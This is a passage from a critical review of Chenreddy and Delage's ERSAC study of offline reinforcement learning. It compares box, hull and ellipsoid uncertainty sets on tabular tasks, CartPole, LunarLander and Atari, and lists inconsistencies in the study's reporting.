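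The tabular tests used ensembles of 100 critics, a discount factor of 0.9 and an entropy weight of 0.01. Chenreddy and Delage ran each setting with ten random seeds.

### Risk-seeking and risk-averse data

The three behaviour policies differ in their attitude to risk, which affects the actions that the data cover. Ordinary training values an action by the average of its possible outcomes. Chenreddy and Delage replaced this average with an expectile, which gives different weights to outcomes below and above it. In their convention, the expectile at level τ is the number z for which

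τ × (average shortfall below z) = (1 − τ) × (average excess above z),

where an outcome above z counts as a shortfall of zero, and an outcome below z as an excess of zero. At τ = 0.5 the expectile is the ordinary mean. If an action leads to 0 or 10 with equal probability, its expectile is 9 at τ = 0.1, 5 at τ = 0.5 and 1 at τ = 0.9. A policy trained with τ = 0.1 is therefore risk-seeking, and one trained with τ = 0.9 is risk-averse. (Many texts attach τ to the excess instead, which reverses the meaning.) The expectile replaces the average at every step, so its effect compounds over the future.

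During data collection, each behaviour policy took a random action 10% of the time. In machine replacement, which has two actions, half of these random picks match the action the policy would have taken. The smallest dataset has 100 steps, so it contains about five departures from the policy, spread over ten states. The data will typically include only one of the two actions in at least half of the states.

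If the critics keep a separate estimate for each state and action, their estimates for an unrecorded action stay at their initial values. The scale of those initial values then determines how pessimistic each set makes the action's estimated value. Chenreddy and Delage do not report this scale.

### How to read the scores

Chenreddy and Delage normalise the scores on the small tasks. On a scale of 100, the formula is

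100 × (V − V_random) / (V_reference − V_random),

where V is the average return of the learned policy, V_random that of a policy that acts at random, and V_reference that of a strong policy. A negative score is worse than acting at random.

In the tabular tasks, the reference is the optimal policy, so the maximum score is 100. For CartPole and LunarLander, the reference is the policy trained with τ = 0.5, which may not be optimal, so a learner can score above 100. The highest score on LunarLander was 110. No score on CartPole exceeded 100, presumably because the reference policy already reaches the maximum episode length.

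### Results with the least data

The table shows scores for the smallest datasets, averaged over the three behaviour policies. A dash means that Chenreddy and Delage report no result for that combination.

| | Box (SAC-N) | Hull | 90% ellipsoid | 100% ellipsoid | Sampled epinet, 90% ellipsoid | Closed-form epinet, 90% ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine replacement | 84 | 86 | 90 | 89 | – | – |
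| RiverSwim | 47 | 58 | 60 | 55 | – | – |
| CartPole | 76 | 74 | 79 | – | 79 | 77 |
| LunarLander | 69 | 74 | 97 | – | 97 | 97 |

Most of these averages have a margin of error of 2 or 3 points. The differences on CartPole are barely larger than that, but those on RiverSwim and LunarLander are much larger.

Chenreddy and Delage write that the hull consistently outperformed the box on CartPole and LunarLander, but on the smallest CartPole datasets it scored higher only with neutral data (72 against 70). It scored lower than the box with risk-seeking data (81 against 84) and risk-averse data (70 against 73).

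The ellipsoid did surprisingly well on LunarLander for so few landings. With risk-averse data, it learned a policy that scored 97, compared with 78 for the behaviour policy and 67 for the box. CartPole is usually considered the easier task, but the ellipsoid averaged only 79 there with the same number of steps.

None of the methods matched a good behaviour policy when data were scarce. The neutral behaviour policy scored 100 on every small task. Policies learned with the 90% ellipsoid from the smallest neutral datasets scored 91 in machine replacement, 62 in RiverSwim, 73 in CartPole and 96 in LunarLander. A learner that copied the most common recorded action might have done better, but the tests on the small tasks include no imitation method. They therefore show which set works best within ERSAC, but not whether ERSAC is a good choice for such data.

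### Which data favour the ellipsoid

Chenreddy and Delage think epistemic uncertainty is highest with risk-averse data, so the ellipsoid should gain the most there. The next table shows the ellipsoid's lead over the box, in points, for each of the smallest datasets.

| Lead of the 90% ellipsoid | Risk-seeking data | Neutral data | Risk-averse data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine replacement | 8 | 4 | 5 |
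| RiverSwim | 29 | 6 | 3 |
| CartPole | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| LunarLander | 26 | 28 | 30 |

On CartPole and LunarLander, the lead grows as the behaviour policy becomes more risk-averse, but only by 3 or 4 points. In the tabular tasks, it is largest with data from a risk-seeking policy. Dataset size and task affect the lead much more consistently than the policy's level of risk aversion does.

RiverSwim also explains the largest improvement that Chenreddy and Delage claim, which is that the hull and the 90% ellipsoid outperformed the box by up to 75% when data were scarce. With the smallest risk-seeking RiverSwim dataset, the box scored 37, the hull 64 and the ellipsoid 66, which are gains of 73% and 78%. No other tabular dataset produced a gain near that size. The ellipsoid's gain was 11% with neutral RiverSwim data and 6% with risk-averse data. Averaged over the three behaviour policies, the box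 scored 47 and the ellipsoid 60, a gain of about 28%. In machine replacement, the average gain was 7%.

Gains from a low starting point also look larger as percentages. The ellipsoid beats the box by 28 points on LunarLander, almost the same as the 29 points in that one RiverSwim setting, but the LunarLander gain is only 41%.

The RiverSwim dataset behind the claim is puzzling. In the usual version of the task, the best policy always swims upstream, and a risk-seeking agent has even more reason to do so. Yet the risk-seeking behaviour policy scored −20, worse than acting at random, while the risk-averse one scored 34. Chenreddy and Delage do not explain the difference.

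### Results with more data

The methods converge as the datasets grow.

| | Box (SAC-N) | Hull | 90% ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine replacement, middle size | 97 | 96 | 95 |
| Machine replacement, largest | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| RiverSwim, middle size | 96 | 97 | 98 |
| RiverSwim, largest | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| CartPole, middle size | 96 | 98 | 100 |
| CartPole, largest | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| LunarLander, middle size | 93 | 99 | 101 |
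| LunarLander, largest | 98 | 100 | 104 |

Using ten times as much data raised the box's score on RiverSwim from 47 to 96, a far larger gain than changing the set produced. With the largest datasets, a clear difference between the sets remained only on LunarLander.

Chenreddy and Delage conclude that the hull and the ellipsoids approach the optimum faster than the box. In machine replacement, however, the ellipsoids were slower than the box. At the middle dataset size, the box scored 97, the 90% ellipsoid 95 and the 100% ellipsoid 94. The gap was widest with neutral data, where the box scored 97, the hull 98, the 90% ellipsoid 94 and the 100% ellipsoid 92. With the largest risk-seeking dataset, the box and the hull scored 98 and both ellipsoids 96.

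These differences are small, but the gap between 97 and 92 exceeds the reported margins of error. The cause is unclear. The ellipsoid can favour mixed policies where a deterministic one is best, but so can the hull, which did as well as the box.

### 90% and 100% coverage

Chenreddy and Delage compared the two coverage levels only in the tabular tasks. The 90% ellipsoid scored higher on ten of the 18 datasets, the same on seven and lower on one. The largest difference was 9 points, on the smallest risk-seeking RiverSwim dataset. Most of the other differences were 1 or 2 points.

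They describe the smaller ellipsoid as consistently better. Chenreddy (2025) reported an earlier version of the same tests in a doctoral thesis, *Conditional Robust Optimization for Data-driven Decision-Making*, and wrote that the smaller ellipsoid was "often" better, which fits the numbers more closely.

Both versions suggest that 90% coverage helps by excluding outlying critics. Lower coverage could also help when there are no outliers, because it reduces the penalty for every policy. With 100 normally distributed samples and two actions, the 100% radius is typically a little above 3 and the 90% radius is about 2.15, so the penalty falls by roughly a third. One could separate the two effects by keeping all the critics and multiplying the 100% radius by a constant.

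The tests also don't show that 90% is the best coverage level. With two actions and normally distributed samples, an ellipsoid with about 56% coverage already gives a 90% confidence bound for a fixed policy. If the improvement from 100% to 90% came from less pessimism, a still smaller ellipsoid might do better. Chenreddy and Delage used 90% in all later tests, including Atari games with many more actions, where the same coverage level requires a much larger radius.

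### Policy entropy

Chenreddy and Delage also tracked the entropy of the policies during training on CartPole and LunarLander. Policies trained with the box had consistently lower entropy than those trained with the hull, the 90% ellipsoid or the epinet, so they were closer to always taking the same action. The theory predicts this, because only the box gives the agent no protection for mixing actions.

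One proposed explanation for the results is that the box makes policies deterministic too early, while the other sets encourage exploration and so help the learner find better actions. But an offline agent never collects new data, so it cannot benefit from exploration in the usual sense. Higher entropy could still help during training, because a nearly deterministic actor is slow to move away from a poor action.

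The results suggest that higher entropy alone is not enough to raise the score. On the smallest CartPole datasets, the hull averaged 2 points less than the box, even though its policies had higher entropy. On LunarLander, both the hull and the ellipsoid had higher entropy than the box, but only the ellipsoid scored much higher.

The interpretation of the entropy gap also depends on how the entropy weight was set. Chenreddy describes a version of SAC-N that adjusts the weight during training to keep entropy near a target, while the tabular tests used a fixed weight of 0.01. Neither version of the study gives the setting for CartPole and LunarLander. With a fixed weight, the gap would reflect the shape of the set and the scale of the action values. With automatic adjustment, the algorithm would have pushed the entropy of all the policies towards a target, and the gap would mean that it had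 not fully succeeded.

### Atari games

For the Atari tests, Chenreddy and Delage used existing datasets from Minari, a public collection, and did not vary the behaviour policy's attitude to risk. They trained each method with three random seeds and added three established offline methods to the comparison: CQL, IQL and BRAC-BCQ. IQL learns values by expectile regression without evaluating unrecorded actions. BRAC-BCQ, which keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour, scored lowest in every game, between 18 and 55.

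| | Box (SAC-N) | Hull | Ensemble ellipsoid | Closed-form epinet ellipsoid | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 58 | 62 | 64 | 66 | 71 | 68 |
| Pong | 78 | 80 | 82 | 83 | 86 | 84 |
| Q*bert | 54 | 60 | 62 | 64 | 63 | 66 |
| Seaquest | 33 | 42 | 46 | 49 | 47 | 45 |
| Hero | 38 | 50 | 55 | 58 | 52 | 56 |
| Average | 52 | 59 | 62 | 64 | 64 | 64 |

The order of the ERSAC variants is the same in every game: box, hull, ensemble ellipsoid, epinet ellipsoid. The epinet ellipsoid beat both CQL and IQL only in Seaquest and Hero, and its average over the five games is practically the same as theirs.

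The standard deviations are mostly between 4 and 8 points. With three seeds and a standard deviation of 5 for each method, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 4 points. The epinet's leads of 16 and 20 points over SAC-N in Seaquest and Hero are therefore clear. Its 5-point lead in Pong and its leads of 2 to 6 points over CQL and IQL could be due to chance.

The advantage over the box was largest in Seaquest and Hero, which have 18 actions each, compared with 4 in Breakout and 6 in Pong and Q*bert. This fits the idea that the box is too pessimistic because it combines the worst value of every action, but five games are too few to separate the effect of the number of actions from other differences between the games. Chenreddy and Delage instead point to sparse rewards and limited coverage in Seaquest and Hero.

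They also suggest that the epinet ellipsoid did well in Pong and Breakout because it shrinks when epistemic uncertainty is low. They don't report the sets' sizes during training, which would have tested this explanation directly.

In the Atari tests, the trained policies acted deterministically during evaluation, so their gains must come from training rather than from hedging between actions at test time. Training must have improved the value estimates or the choice of the most probable action.

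### Why the hull trailed on LunarLander

The worst-case Q-vector depends on the policy for both the hull and the ellipsoid, and Chenreddy and Delage present this as a main advantage over the box. But on the smallest LunarLander datasets, the hull scored 74, only 5 points above the box and 23 below the ellipsoid, so policy dependence alone cannot explain the ellipsoid's result.

In RiverSwim, by contrast, the hull gained 11 points over the box and the ellipsoid gained 13. In the Atari games, the hull achieved about two thirds of the ensemble ellipsoid's average gain. Even these figures don't isolate the effect of policy dependence, because a hull is also smaller than the box built from the same samples and therefore less pessimistic.

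If the samples are roughly normal, the difference in overall pessimism between the two sets is in the wrong direction to explain the results. The hull of 100 samples would subtract about 2.5 standard deviations of the policy's value, and the 90% ellipsoid for LunarLander's four actions would subtract about 2.8, making the ellipsoid slightly more cautious. With fewer critics, the hull would be even less cautious.

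Machine replacement provides more direct evidence against this explanation. The 100% ellipsoid is at least as pessimistic as the hull of the same samples, yet it scored higher on all three of the smallest machine-replacement datasets, averaging 89 against 86. In RiverSwim, the 100% ellipsoid scored 55 against the hull's 58, but with coverage reduced to 90%, the ellipsoid scored slightly higher than the hull. Less pessimism therefore seems to help in some tasks but not all. Zhang, Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Robust-Ensemble Soft Actor-Critic (RE-SAC)*, also caution that higher value estimates do not necessarily lead to a better policy.

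Outlying critics are another possible cause. After training on only a handful of landings, a few of the networks may give very low values in some states. One such network is enough to determine the hull's worst case, whereas a 90% ellipsoid can exclude it. The closed-form epinet avoids such outliers because its distribution is Gaussian, and it also scored 97.

The ellipsoid may also be easier to train with. The hull's worst-case vector comes from a single critic, so that critic's errors directly affect the actor's gradient, and a small change in the policy can change which critic is used. The ellipsoid's vector combines all the critics and usually changes smoothly. This could explain why a 100% ellipsoid did better than the hull in machine replacement despite being more pessimistic.

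The LunarLander tests cannot separate these explanations, because shape, size and smoothness all change together. A 100% ellipsoid would include the outlying critics but remain smooth, so if it also scored about 97, outliers would be an unlikely cause of the hull's low score. A hull built without the most extreme critics would also test whether outliers are the cause. Chenreddy and Delage combined the epinet only with ellipsoids. If a hull of epinet samples scored well, the problem would lie in the ensemble's samples, not in the hull's shape.

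ERSAC also uses the same set in both the critics' training target and the actor's objective. Zhang and colleagues study how the target combines critics and, separately, how gradients reach the actor. A similar test for ERSAC could use the hull in the target and the ellipsoid in the actor, then swap them.

The box may have been at a disadvantage for a simpler reason, the number of critics, which is its only direct control over caution. An and colleagues tuned this number for each task, whereas Chenreddy and Delage report results for a single ensemble size in each tabular task. Going from 100 critics to 10 would lower the box's penalty by about one standard deviation, so a smaller ensemble might have closed part of the gap, especially with little data. The ellipsoid had two coverage levels in the tabular tests, and the 90% results there are from the better one.

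### Gaps in the reporting

Several details in the two versions of the study are missing or inconsistent:

- **RiverSwim's behaviour policies.** The summary of results gives their average score as 5. The detailed results list −20, 100 and 34, which average 38. For the other three small tasks, the two sources agree to within 2 points.
- **The hull on LunarLander.** The summary gives 99 for the middle-sized datasets, but the detailed scores of 98, 99 and 92 average 96. The ellipsoid's lead over the hull there is thus about 5 points instead of 2.
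- **Atari scores.** Chenreddy and Delage call them average episodic returns, but a game of Pong cannot end with more than 21 points, and the scores for Pong run from 55 to 86. They are probably normalised, though the study does not say against what.
- **Evaluation episodes.** The main text says that each tabular score averages 100 episodes, while the appendix says 1,000. The thesis contains the same mismatch.
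- **Margins of error.** The detailed tables describe them as 90% confidence intervals, but the appendix says that the study reports standard deviations. With ten seeds, a standard deviation is about 1.7 times as wide as a 90% interval for the mean.
- **Ensemble sizes.** The figure of 100 critics appears only in the description of the tabular tests. The missing number matters for the ellipsoid in Atari games with 18 actions, where the covariance matrix has an inverse only with at least 19 critics.

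The thesis and the 2026 paper give the same detailed scores for all four small tasks, so they report one set of experiments, not a replication. Only the paper includes the Atari tests. Chenreddy and Delage have published their code, so other researchers could check the inconsistent figures and run the missing combinations on LunarLander.
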